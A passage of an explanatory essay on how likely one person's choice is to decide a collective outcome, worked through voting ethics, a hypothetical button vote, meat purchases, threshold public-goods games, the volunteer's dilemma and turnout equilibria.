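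By Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan's method, a swing voter's ballot in New Mexico can have an expected social benefit of $50,000. If the chance of deciding the election is 1 in 10 million, that implies a difference of $500 billion between the candidates, or about $1,700 for each of 300 million Americans. 80,000 Hours' guide *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* relies on the same comparison between a small chance of deciding an election and the scale of what governments do.

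### Barnett's two conditions

In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett works out when the expected benefit of a vote to everyone exceeds its cost to the voter. The calculation includes a factor of one half because of ties. Suppose a coin toss settles a tied election between Daisy and her opponent, Donald. If the other voters have tied, a vote for Daisy raises her chance of winning from one half to one. If they have left her one vote behind, it raises her chance from zero to one half. A decisive vote therefore raises her chance by one half, so the expected benefit of voting for her is ½ × *B* × *d*, where *B* is the total benefit of her winning and *d* is the pivot probability.

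The factor of one half applies to a choice between voting and staying home. Someone who will definitely vote for one candidate or the other decides the election outright if the other votes are tied.

Barnett then sets two conditions:

- **Stakes:** the average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate is more than twice the cost of voting (*b* > 2*c*).
- **Chances:** the probability of casting the decisive vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens (*d* ≥ 1/*N*).

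Since *B* is *b* × *N*, the expected benefit is ½ × *b* × *N* × *d*. The chances condition makes *N* × *d* at least 1, so the expected benefit is at least ½*b*, and the stakes condition makes ½*b* larger than the cost.

Barnett applies this to Brennan's example of a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public in an election with 122,293,322 voters. The average benefit is about $270 per voter. If the pivot probability is exactly 1/*N*, a vote for this candidate has an expected benefit of ½ × $33 billion ÷ 122,293,322, or $134.92. Using the coin-flip model, Brennan had calculated $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ for the same stakes.

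The $134.92 goes to the whole country, and the voter's own share is about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Barnett's argument therefore doesn't give a self-interested voter a reason to vote. Barnett concludes that someone who gives every citizen's interests equal weight often has good reason to vote in order to change the result.

The stakes condition does not always hold, because two candidates may have similar platforms, or one may help the countryside about as much as the other helps the cities. But Barnett notes that the US government raises about $10,000 in tax per citizen each year, so a president who spent it 5 percent more efficiently would be worth $500 per citizen. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost more than $4,000 per citizen. Liron and Enoch doubt the chances condition but accept the stakes condition for many elections.

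### Being wrong about the better side

Barnett's paper convinced Brennan that the coin-flip model makes a decisive vote look far too unlikely. But in *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020), Brennan argued that if a voter in New Mexico can do $50,000 worth of expected good by choosing the better candidate, the same voter can do as much expected harm by choosing the worse one. Brennan's book *The Ethics of Voting* had argued that nobody has a duty to vote, and that anyone who does vote must do so carefully and for the common good. A larger chance of being decisive makes it harder to deny a duty to vote, but easier to defend a duty to vote carefully. An earlier post, *On the Probability of Being Decisive*, concludes that most Americans have a duty to abstain if Gelman's estimates are right.

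Brennan's reason is that voters judge badly. According to *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), most people's loyalty to a party comes from accidents of history and has little to do with evidence, so they should think their votes are as likely to do harm as good. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time.) Brennan and the philosopher Christopher Freiman developed the argument in *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism*. Its main point, as Liron and Enoch put it, is that the less sure voters are that their vote would change things for the better, the less sure they can be that it is worth casting.

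With this doubt included, the expected benefit is multiplied by 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the probability that the voter has picked the better candidate, if a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good. Barnett's $134.92 becomes about $67 for a voter who is 75 percent likely to be right and about $27 at 60 percent. At 50 percent it is zero, and at 40 percent the vote does about $27 worth of expected harm.

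Voters who are only as accurate as a coin toss therefore waste their time but do no expected harm to others. Voters do expected harm only if they are wrong more often than a coin toss would be, and those who knew this about themselves could do good by switching sides. Brennan's duty to abstain thus applies mainly to people who are worse than chance and don't know it.

Many voters, however, may have only a 50 percent chance of picking the better candidate. If one candidate is worse for the country as a whole, then in an election close enough for one vote to matter, nearly half the voters back that candidate, and a voter picked at random is right about half the time. Anyone who claims better odds needs some reason to trust their own judgement over that of the people voting the other way, most of whom are just as confident.

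The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis* (2020) that voters often do have reason to act on a tiny chance of deciding an election. They need a justified belief that one candidate is better overall and that the contest is likely to be close, but not a precise figure for how much better. A simple rule, such as opposing an openly authoritarian candidate, can justify the belief that one is better. Nobody can foresee all the effects of an election, but the unforeseen ones cancel out of the expected value unless a voter has some special reason to expect them to favour one side.

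A commenter on the post argues that American politics tends to swing back, so a good president now may lead to a bad one later. Chappell finds this more troubling than any of Brennan's arguments, but replies that some changes last because people come to rely on public services once they have them. Chappell adds that backlashes are unlikely, on average, to match the changes that provoke them. If that is right, some voters in some elections have a *q* well above one half. That is enough for Barnett's argument, which assumes a well-informed voter, but it doesn't show that the typical voter is well informed.

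### Other uses of the time

Barnett compares voting only with staying home. Brennan and Freiman's *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote* (2025) compares it with working an extra hour and donating the pay. In the 2020 presidential election, a voter in Washington, DC, had a 1 in 240 trillion chance of casting the decisive vote. Even if electing the better candidate were worth $1 trillion, that vote's expected benefit would be less than half a cent, compared with $100 from a well-paid worker donating an hour's wages to an effective charity.

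The comparison is closer in a swing state. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, uses $5,000 as the price of saving a life through a malaria charity, so a $100 donation saves a fiftieth of a life on average. With a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive, and the factor of one half for ties, a vote does as much good as that donation if electing the better candidate would save the equivalent of 400,000 lives. That is a large number, but a president's decisions on war and health could make that much difference.

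The time spent on voting also includes the time it takes to choose well. Econlib's *How Is Voting Like the SAT* reports Freiman's comparison with the American college entrance test, which takes a few hours to sit but years to prepare for. Ten hours of reading before the vote would raise the number of lives that must be at stake to justify voting from 400,000 to 4.4 million. The increase is smaller for someone who uses the same reading in several elections, and there is no increase for someone who would have followed the news anyway.

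Freiman imagines a lake in which hundreds of children are drowning. Volunteers are building a fence around it, and a newcomer can either join them or work as a lifeguard and save several children. Because the fence has either more than enough builders or far too few, one more makes no difference, so the newcomer should be a lifeguard. This conclusion depends on Freiman's assumption that the newcomer isn't pivotal. If the newcomer instead had a 2 percent chance of being the builder who made the fence succeed, and the fence would save 500 children, building would save 10 in expectation. Freiman accepts the same reasoning for fundraising, where a donation to an appeal nearing its target can be worth more than one that is certain to save a life.

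### The button vote in expected lives

Soave and Kreuder are right that any one press is very unlikely to decide the outcome. But in the button vote, as in an election, the stakes grow with the size of the group as fast as the chance of deciding the outcome shrinks.

Suppose a presser counts each stranger's life as 1 and their own as *w*. The presser's choice matters to the others only if about half of them have pressed blue, and in that case pressing blue saves all of those people, or *n*/2 lives. The chance of this is the density at 50 percent divided by *n*. Multiplying the two gives an expected saving of half the density, whatever the size of the population. (This half is the share of people who pressed blue, and has nothing to do with ties.) Against it stands the presser's own death if blue fails. So pressing blue saves more lives in expectation if

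½ × belief density at 50 percent > *w* × the chance that blue fails

When *w* = 1, the presser's life counts as much as a stranger's, and the answer depends only on what the presser believes about the others.

| Belief about blue's share | Density at 50% | Others' lives saved, on average, by pressing blue | Chance that blue fails | Choice that saves more lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 58%, standard deviation 5 points | 2.2 | 1.1 | 5.5% | Blue, by 20 to 1 |
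| Bell curve around 30%, standard deviation 5 points | 0.0027 | 0.0013 | Over 99.99% | Red, by 750 to 1 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | Neither |
| Any single peak above 50% | At least 2*F* | At least *F* | *F* | Blue is at least as good |

The first belief is a plausible reading of the polls. In YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), a survey of American adults, 64 percent chose blue and 19 percent chose red. Telling a pollster "blue" risks nothing, so it makes sense to expect a lower share in a real vote. Someone who expects 58 percent to choose blue, and presses blue, has a 1 in 3.6 billion chance of saving 4 billion people, or 1.1 lives on average, and a 5.5 percent risk of dying. Red is the better choice for them only if they value their own life more than the lives of about 20 others.

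Someone who expects about 30 percent of people to press blue would almost certainly die by pressing it, with a negligible chance of rescuing anyone. At *w* = 1, red is clearly better.

For someone with no idea how others will vote, pressing red and pressing blue lead to the same number of deaths on average. The number of others who press blue is equally likely to be any of the 8 billion values from 0 to 7,999,999,999. At one of these values, pressing blue saves 4 billion people, which averages to half a life saved. At 4 billion of them, the person who presses blue dies along with the other blue pressers, which averages to half a life lost.

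The last row follows from the reasoning behind Ord's floor on the pivot probability. Let *F* be the chance that blue fails. If the belief has a single peak, and that peak is above 50 percent, then the density at 50 percent is at least 2*F*, so half the density is at least *F*.

Pressing blue can save more lives than it takes, on average, even when the presser expects blue to lose. If the forecast of blue's share has a standard deviation of 5 points, someone who expects 45 percent has an 84 percent chance of dying by pressing blue but saves 2.4 other lives on average. The presser's chance of dying equals the average number of others saved when the expected share is about 41.5 percent.

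Agarwal's claim that red does better in expectation on most beliefs is therefore too broad for someone who counts every life equally. But most people value their own life above a stranger's, and a parent might add the harm that their death would do to their children, which raises *w* further. If someone's belief is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, any *w* above 1 favours red. If it is spread evenly from 40 to 60 percent, the density is 5 and blue has a 50 percent chance of failing, so red is better only if *w* is above 5. People who agree about how the others will vote can still disagree about which button to press, because they differ over how much risk they should take for strangers.

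### One more chicken

If a shop orders chickens by the case of 25, each purchase of a chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so it adds one bird to the shop's orders on average. The size of the case makes no difference, since a case of 1,000 would give a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding 1,000 birds. Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have each used similar reasoning to argue that the uncertain effect of one purchase is no excuse for ignoring the harm that buyers do together.

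Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, replies that an individual's chance of making a difference is often much smaller than such averages suggest. Shops and wholesalers keep spare stock and throw some of it away, which can absorb a small change in sales before anyone orders less. Another of Chappell's posts, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), describes how the philosopher Julia Nefsky uses this point to argue that customers who know about these buffers can be confident that their purchase is nowhere near a threshold.

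Buying one chicken can have an expected effect far below one chicken. Suppose a shop orders nine cases of 25 chickens for next week if it has sold between 200 and 224 this week, and ten if it has sold between 225 and 249, and throws away any left over. A customer knows that the other customers buy about 212 chickens a week, with a standard deviation of 4. Buying one more changes the order only if the others buy exactly 199 or exactly 224, which together have a probability of about 1 in 600. The expected effect is therefore 25/600, or about 0.04 of a chicken.

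But if the other customers usually bought about 224, one more purchase would have about a 1 in 10 chance of triggering an extra case, for an expected effect of 2.5 chickens. Averaged over all sales levels between 200 and 225, the effect is one bird per purchase. Customers who know that sales are far from a threshold can therefore expect to have less effect than average, but only because customers at other shops have more. Someone who doesn't know where sales stand should still expect to add about one bird to the order.

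*Two Inadequate Arguments Against Moral Vegetarianism* makes a simpler reply. A supermarket that sells about 100 steaks a day may stock 110 to be safe, but it will still cut its order if sales fall below some level, and the same is true if it keeps twice as much spare stock. So buffers move the thresholds without removing them. This doesn't refute Budolfson's main point, because a customer might know that the moved threshold is still far off.

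McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, argue that meat producers compete fiercely on price and so have little room to keep raising birds that nobody buys. Their case is stronger for long-run effects than for next week's order, since a shop that wastes stock every week has a reason to change its ordering rule. Even in the long run, buying one fewer bird would reduce production by somewhat less than one bird on average, because the price falls slightly and others buy a little more.

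In *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), Chappell asks how many people would have to change their habits to break through the buffers. If no realistic campaign could recruit that many, a campaign would achieve nothing either, so the advice to the individual matches the advice to the group. This removes the paradox in the extreme case. It does less when a campaign could recruit the 5,000 people it needs but has only 50, because the 51st person can be nearly sure of making no difference.

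How closely real supply chains match Budolfson's description is still disputed. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* concludes that attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. Customers can sometimes see how much meat a shop throws away, but they can hardly know how close a slaughterhouse or hatchery is to cutting its output, so the average is a reasonable guess.

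### Ignoring very small chances

All these calculations multiply a small probability by a large stake. Some philosophers think that a probability below a certain point should count as zero. Bradley Monton defends this view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, when the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000.

A cutoff at Buffon's level would rule out voting to change the outcome in almost any large election. Monton's own cutoff, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, would not exclude even a vote in Washington, DC, let alone a blue press with a 1 in 3.6 billion chance of being decisive. It would exclude votes with the odds Brennan gets from the coin-flip model, but those odds are wrong. So accepting the principle settles little about threshold decisions until someone also defends a particular cutoff.

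The usual argument for a cutoff is that maximizing expected value can lead people to accept terrible gambles. In an example from *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the devil offers someone with a year to live ten happy years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. He then repeatedly offers ten times as many years in exchange for another 0.1 percent cut in the chance of success. Each trade greatly increases the expected years of life, but after some 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is less than 1 in 10²¹. Stopping early would have given ten billion years with a probability above 0.99.

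A series of smaller gambles can also support taking a long shot. *Expected Utility Maximization* compares a treatment that is certain to save one person with a drug that has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000, and favours the drug because it saves ten people on average. *On Expected Utility, Part 2* considers someone who is always indifferent between saving a number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or none. After 32 such steps, saving one person for certain is as good as a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of saving 4.3 billion, which is close to what a blue press offers. Rejecting the final gamble therefore means rejecting one of the coin tosses. The essay argues that people who switch preferences partway through such a sequence can end up paying to exchange one gamble for another and then paying again to change back.

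The devil's victim can resist without ignoring any probabilities, by denying that a life ten times as long is always ten times as good. That reply is harder to defend in the button vote, because it would imply that the deaths of 4 billion people are less than twice as bad as the deaths of 2 billion, though each of the additional people has as much to lose as the others.

Barnett makes two replies to readers who dismiss a 1 in 100 million chance. First, even if they may ignore it, voting still often has a positive expected value, which most philosophers had denied. Second, ignoring such chances can have bad consequences, for which Barnett cites Parfit. Suppose nuclear engineers ignored every risk of one in a million or less. If each of the many components in many reactors had a one in a million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe, one would soon happen.

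Parfit's example works because the engineers run the same risk many times. A voter with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding each presidential election has only about a 1 in 670,000 chance of deciding one in a lifetime of 15 elections. The chances add up across all the voters who follow the same rule, but then the question is what everybody should do, and a single voter may reasonably ask why that should settle their own choice.

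Another objection applies even to a single decision. In *Deontological Decision Theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that ignoring improbable possibilities makes a decision depend on how the chooser divides the possibilities. Suppose a presser who expects 58 percent for blue ignores every possibility with a chance below one in a million. The presser then ignores the pivotal count, which has a chance of 1 in 3.6 billion. But every other exact count of blue votes also has a chance of about 1 in a billion or less, so ignoring them all would leave nothing to consider. This rule favours red only if the presser treats the pivotal count as a separate possibility and groups the billions of counts at which blue fails into one.

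## What happens when everyone reasons from their chance of being pivotal?

A neighbour who expects each of the other four to pay for the footbridge with probability one half has a 0.375 chance of being pivotal. The other four can do the same calculation, and if the result changes whether they pay, the first neighbour's belief about them was wrong. Beliefs are stable only if they stay true when everybody acts on them, and the group's choices then form a Nash equilibrium.

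### Equilibria of the bridge game

Suppose the price of the bridge falls from 10 to 6 for each payer. It still needs three payers and is still worth 30 to each of the five neighbours, so each payer's cost is now 0.2 of the benefit.

At this price too, there is an equilibrium in which nobody pays, and there are others in which exactly three neighbours pay. Palfrey and Rosenthal also found equilibria in which people pay with some probability, so nobody knows in advance who will pay. Neighbours will choose at random only if paying and not paying are equally good for them. Paying costs 6 and adds an expected benefit of 30 times the pivot probability, so the two options are equally good when the pivot probability is 0.2. In general, the pivot probability must equal the cost divided by the benefit.

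If each of *n* people pays with the same probability *p*, and the group needs *k* payers, then

pivot probability = (number of ways to choose *k* − 1 people from *n* − 1) × *p*^(*k*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*)

For the bridge, the chance of being pivotal is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², which equals 0.2 when *p* is about 24 or 76 percent. If everyone pays with probability 76 percent, the neighbours build the bridge 91 percent of the time, and each gains 22.6 on average. At 24 percent, they build it 9 percent of the time and gain 1.4. If three neighbours were sure to pay and the other two never did, the average gain across all five would be higher, at 26.4.

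After a small disturbance, the neighbours return to paying 76 percent of the time, but they move away from 24 percent. If they pay slightly more often than 76 percent of the time, the pivot probability falls below 0.2, paying is no longer worthwhile, and they cut back. If they pay slightly less often, paying becomes worthwhile again. At 24 percent, a slight increase raises the pivot probability and draws in more payers, while a slight decrease drives the rate down to zero. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) accordingly classifies the higher rate and universal refusal as the stable outcomes when everyone follows the same strategy, and the lower rate as the tipping point between them.

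In the bridge game, a neighbour's chance of being pivotal is highest, at 0.375, when everyone pays with probability 0.5. At a price of 12, the cost would be 0.4 of the benefit, which is above that maximum, so paying would not be worthwhile whatever probability of paying they shared. The neighbours would then have to settle on which three of them pay or go without the bridge.

### The volunteer's dilemma

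When one contribution is enough, everyone refusing is no longer an equilibrium, because anyone could supply the benefit alone. Diekmann introduced this case in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo give the example of a driver who passes a broken traffic signal and wonders whether to phone the authorities, knowing that many other commuters face the same choice.

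Suppose that for each driver, the burden of calling is a fifth of the benefit of a working signal. In the equilibrium where all drivers behave alike, each must be indifferent between calling and not calling, so the chance that none of the others calls is 0.2, whether there are two drivers or two thousand. The chance that nobody calls is 0.2 multiplied by a driver's own chance of not calling. Each driver is less likely to call in a larger group, so the chance that nobody calls is higher.

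With two drivers, each calls with probability 80 percent, and the chance that someone reports the signal is 96 percent. With five drivers, each calls with probability 33 percent, and the chance of a report is 87 percent. With 100, each calls with probability 1.6 percent, and the chance of a report is about 80 percent, close to its limit. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, a 2020 paper on rescues by passersby, describes the same pattern, in which the chance that somebody rescues an injured person settles at a fixed value as the crowd grows.

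Extra drivers bring no gain here. An indifferent driver does exactly as well as one who always calls, and who therefore always gets a working signal but pays for the call. Diekmann found that players in the mixed equilibrium expect no more than they could guarantee themselves by volunteering. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments usually confirm the prediction that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but not the prediction that help becomes rarer.

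### Larger groups

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that larger groups do less to further their common interests. Nöldeke and Peña proved a version of this for games that need more than one contributor. They studied equilibria in which everyone contributes with the same probability, and focused on the one where that probability is highest. If the threshold, cost and benefit stay fixed, each additional person lowers this probability, the average gain and the chance of success.

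The table applies this to a bridge that still needs three payers at a price of 6 and is still worth 30 to everyone.

| Size of group | Chance that each person pays | Average number of payers | Chance that the group builds the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 3.8 | 91% |
| 10 | 36% | 3.6 | 77% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 3.3 | 65% |
| Very large | Near 0 | 3.3 | 64% |

The chance of success levels off because the average number of payers does too, but this doesn't happen at every threshold. If the bridge needed six payers, groups of up to 22 could support an equilibrium with some payment. In a group of 23, the pivot probability could never reach 0.2, so people who all reasoned alike would refuse to pay. A lower price would prevent this collapse. At very low prices, though, each person added to a large group raises the average number of payers, and so the group's average spending, while still lowering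 the chance of success.

These results assume that everyone faces the same cost and knows it. Nöldeke and Peña point out that some of the results can reverse when costs differ and are private. In a volunteer's dilemma with private costs, a larger group is more likely to include someone who hardly minds helping, and its members can be better off as a result.

Many thresholds grow with the group, as a majority does. With 101 people and a threshold of 51, the pivot probability peaks at about 8 percent, when each person contributes half the time. A mixed equilibrium therefore exists only if contributing costs less than 8 percent of the benefit. If it costs 5 percent, the two possible contribution rates are about 45 and 55 percent, and at the higher rate the group reaches the threshold about 83 percent of the time. In a group of 10 million that needs a majority, the cost would have to be below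 1/4,000 of the benefit. This is why Palfrey and Rosenthal write that mixed equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows.

With 101 people, exactly 51 contributing is still an equilibrium at any cost below the benefit, since each of the 51 is pivotal. But the group has about 2 × 10²⁹ possible sets of 51 to settle on, compared with ten possible trios for the five neighbours.

### A limit on influence

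*Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 1996) defines a person's influence as the amount by which that person's choice changes the probability of the outcome. It proves that if people choose independently, the number who have more than a given influence cannot exceed a limit that does not depend on the size of the group. This holds for majority rule and for any other rule that turns many choices into one outcome, so changing the rule cannot give a noticeable say to more and more people as the group grows.

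*The Player's Effect* (Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues, 2008) gives a short proof that limits how many people can have a large influence on the outcome when everyone chooses yes or no by tossing a fair coin. Converted to probabilities, the limit is that fewer than 1/*a*² people can each have an influence greater than *a*. Fewer than 100 people can each shift the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, and fewer than 10,000 by more than 1 point.

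The proof compares two ways of measuring how closely the outcome follows the votes. Suppose 400 people could each shift the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The lead is the number of yes votes among them minus the number of no votes. The proof scores success as +½ and failure as −½, and multiplies the score by the lead.

- **Adding up the influences:** each person contributes half of their influence to the average of this product. That is more than 0.05 each, so the average for all 400 is more than 20.
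- **Looking at the size of the lead:** 400 coin tosses typically leave one side ahead by about 20, which is the square root of 400. Since the score is never larger than ½, the product can average no more than about 10.

The two figures contradict each other, so 400 such people cannot exist. The first figure grows in proportion to the number of people, while the second grows only with the square root of that number, and they are equal at 100 people.

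Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky also found that simple majority rule makes average influence as large as possible. In a majority vote among 101 coin-tossers, each has an influence of about 8 percentage points, and the limit would allow at most 157 people to have that much. For 10 million people, no rule can raise average influence above about 1 in 4,000, which is the level in the fair-coin election. A rule can give a few people more influence, for example by letting a committee decide, but it cannot give everybody a perceptible amount.

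Gradwohl and colleagues weakened the assumption of independence, requiring only that any two people's choices be independent of each other, even if larger sets of choices are connected. Becker (2012), in *A note on the number of α-pivotal players*, reached a similar limit by breaking the outcome's variance into parts due to each person. Some such condition is necessary because, if a million people always vote the same way, learning any one vote reveals the result, and each person has the greatest possible effect under the definition in *The Player's Effect*. That definition measures how much a vote reveals about the outcome, and when votes move together, a vote can reveal the whole result without causing any of it.

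### Shared goods that go unfunded

People who barely affect an outcome have little reason to pay for it, or to be honest about what it is worth to them. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them. If these values are independent, the probability of reaching a worthwhile yes falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that yes would be better for the group as a whole.

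Suppose a coastal town could build a sea wall for 15 per resident. The wall is worth either 10 or 30 to each resident, with equal probability, and only the resident knows which. Its average worth is about 20, so a large town should almost certainly build it. An organiser asks each resident what the wall is worth to them, then decides whether to build it and how much each will pay. Residents can refuse any deal that would leave them worse off.

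Let *q* be the chance that the organiser builds the wall if a particular resident answers "10", and let *d* be the amount by which answering "30" raises that chance. The organiser's income has two limits:

- Residents who value the wall at 10 will pay at most 10*q* on average.
- Residents who value it at 30 can always answer "10" instead. They will tell the truth only if it costs them at most 30*d* more, so they pay at most 10*q* + 30*d*.

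The average payment is therefore at most 10*q* + 15*d*. The overall chance of building is *q* + *d*/2, so the average cost per resident is 15 times that, or 15*q* + 7.5*d*. The payments can cover the cost only if *q* is no more than 1.5*d*, so the overall chance of building is at most 2*d*, or twice one resident's influence.

In a town of 10,000 whose organiser treats everyone alike, no resident's influence can exceed 1 percentage point. The organiser can therefore build the wall at most 2 percent of the time, although it would benefit the town almost every time. With a million residents, that limit falls to 0.2 percent. An organiser who could force everyone to pay 15 would not face this limit, but the scheme would no longer require everyone to agree.

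In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) replaced unanimity with a threshold and gave each person a private cost of taking part. Very large groups then succeed with probability one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction of the group shrinks as the group grows.

A rough calculation shows where the dividing line comes from. Take a million people whose costs are spread evenly between zero and the full benefit of success. If the project needs 10,000 of them, the 1 percent with the lowest costs must take part. This includes people whose cost is nearly 1 percent of the benefit, who will take part only if their pivot probability is also nearly 1 percent. But when about 10,000 people take part independently, the chance of any exact number of participants is at most about 0.4 percent, so the project fails. If the project needs only 1,000 people, the required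 pivot probability is about 0.1 percent and the maximum is about 1.3 percent. There is then an equilibrium in which the group succeeds more than 98 percent of the time.

Giving people time to act in turn doesn't reduce the contrast. According to Battaglini and Palfrey's *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, large groups that decide step by step succeed either almost at once or not at all.

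### Turnout

The formula R = PB − C + D treats a voter's pivot probability, *P*, as given. In equilibrium, *P* depends on who else votes, and their decisions depend on their own chances of being pivotal. If everybody stayed at home, a single vote would decide the election, so universal abstention is not an equilibrium if anyone would be willing to vote to choose the winner. If everybody voted, *P* would be tiny, and many people would do better to stay at home.

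Turnout can still be high when voters know the electorate exactly. Suppose that each candidate has 5,000 supporters, everyone knows it, and a coin toss settles a tie. If all 10,000 vote, every vote is pivotal, because anyone who stayed home would turn a tie into a defeat for their candidate. This equilibrium disappears if voters are even slightly uncertain about who will vote. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty* (1985) that when voters don't know one another's costs, only people with almost no cost of voting, or a positive liking for it, turn out in a very large electorate. Downs's paradox therefore remains even when everyone calculates their chance of being pivotal correctly and expects everyone else to do the same.

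For example, suppose a million citizens split evenly between two candidates, and their costs of voting are spread evenly between zero and the full value to them of winning. In equilibrium, about 5,400 people vote, or 0.54 percent. At that turnout, one more vote raises a side's chance of winning by about 0.54 percentage points, so voting is worthwhile for the 0.54 percent of citizens whose cost is below 0.54 percent of the benefit. If 60 percent of citizens prefer one candidate, the race is less close and turnout drops to a few hundred.

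That second collapse happens partly because the coin-flip model assumes that voters know the 60–40 split exactly. If they instead think that one side's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, turnout is about 1,600 in a million. This more realistic assumption makes turnout less sensitive to the split, but turnout among self-interested voters is still unrealistically low.

Roger Myerson's *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games* (1998) made these equilibria easier to calculate. In a Poisson game, the number of players is uncertain and follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent, individually unlikely events occur. The numbers of voters for each side are then independent, and a player has the same beliefs about the number of other players as an outside observer has about the total number of players.

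In *No Midcost Democracy*, Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada (2025) used such a game to study how easy a government should make voting. Some citizens, the partisans, always vote. Voting is equally hard for all the others, who vote only if their chance of changing the result justifies the effort. The majority's choice wins in every equilibrium when voting is hard, because only partisans vote and the majority has more of them. It also wins in every equilibrium when voting takes almost no effort, because everyone votes.

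In between, there are equilibria in which each side wins half the time. An extra vote is more likely to change the result if it goes to the side that expects to trail. So if both sides have supporters who are undecided about voting and face the same cost of doing so, the expected totals must be equal. A larger share of the majority's supporters therefore stays at home.

Suppose that a million citizens split 60–40 and a tenth of each side are partisans who always vote. The majority then gets at least 60,000 votes and the minority at most 400,000. In the coin-toss equilibrium, both sides must get the same total, somewhere between those figures. This happens when voting costs between about 1/2,240 and 1/870 of the benefit, or roughly $4.50 to $11.50 for voters to whom the result is worth $10,000. Gersbach and colleagues found that equilibria in which the majority wins also exist at these costs,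 so their advice to avoid the range is a precaution. The advice also depends on voters knowing the split very precisely. With ordinary polling errors, a trailing side's votes are only slightly more likely to matter than the leader's, and the pressure towards equal totals is much weaker.

### Perceived influence

Some recent models still assume that people vote when their influence outweighs the burden of voting, but not that they estimate their influence correctly. In *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, Meir and Ghalme (2025) let perceived influence be any function that does not rise with the number of voters or with the expected margin, and ask which of these functions can produce substantial turnout in a very large electorate.

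If people's perceived influence vanishes as the electorate grows, even when they expect a tie, only those with no cost of voting turn out. This happens in the coin-flip and Poisson models. But if people who expect a tie always feel at least somewhat influential, however many others vote, and perceived influence vanishes only when they expect a clear margin, there are equilibria with substantial turnout. In all of these, the race is nearly tied.

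Suppose that 60 percent of citizens prefer candidate A and 40 percent prefer B. A quarter of B's supporters vote whatever the cost. Everyone else's voting costs are spread evenly between zero and the benefit of winning. If they vote when their cost is below a third of the benefit, A gets votes from 20 percent of the population. B gets 10 percent from loyal supporters and 10 percent from its other supporters, so the race is tied with 40 percent turnout.

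A stable equilibrium lies just above that point, where A is slightly ahead. If some voters drop out, the race tightens, citizens feel more influential, and some return to voting. If too many vote, A's lead grows and people lose interest. As the electorate grows, A's lead shrinks, and random variation in the vote share shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters. If the lead shrinks more slowly than the random variation, A's chance of winning approaches certainty, but if it shrinks faster, the chance approaches one half.

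Meir and Ghalme suggest three reasons people might feel influential in a close race. They may judge the race from a few acquaintances, they may rely on a rule of thumb that gives most weight to the margin, or they may care more about an election that affects more people. The third reason doesn't require any misjudgment. For a voter who counts everyone's gains, the stakes grow in proportion to the population, more than fast enough for A to win almost every time in this model.

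However, equilibria of this type are nearly tied, while large electorates produce many lopsided results with high turnout. The model can allow for landslides if enough people vote regardless of their influence, but then habit or duty explains much of the turnout, as *D* did in Riker and Ordeshook's formula.

### The button vote with self-interested pressers

With 8 billion self-interested pressers, as with five, the equilibria of the button vote are universal red and every possible blue majority.

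A blue majority is a fragile equilibrium because its members gain nothing by staying in it. Anyone who sees even a tiny chance of blue failing does strictly better with red. Everyone pressing blue with the same probability, strictly between 0 and 100 percent, cannot be an equilibrium, because blue would then have some chance of failing. Universal red is stable because anyone who switches to blue dies.

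If 400 million people, including toddlers, press blue without understanding the rules, it is still an equilibrium for everyone else to press red, and those 400 million die.

Pressers who care about strangers face a harder coordination problem. Suppose each would accept death to save five others on average. If they all expect about 58 percent to press blue, with the 5-point standard deviation used earlier, they will all press blue, and the blue share will be at least as high as they expected. If they all expect about 30 percent, they will all press red. Both expectations are self-reinforcing, so concern for others does not by itself determine which color they choose.

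### Slightly noisy information

Global games are one general method economists use to choose between equilibria in cases like this. In a *global game*, players are slightly unsure about the situation they face, and each has private information about it. Even a very small amount of this uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the method for two players in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied it to large groups, such as speculators deciding whether to attack a currency.

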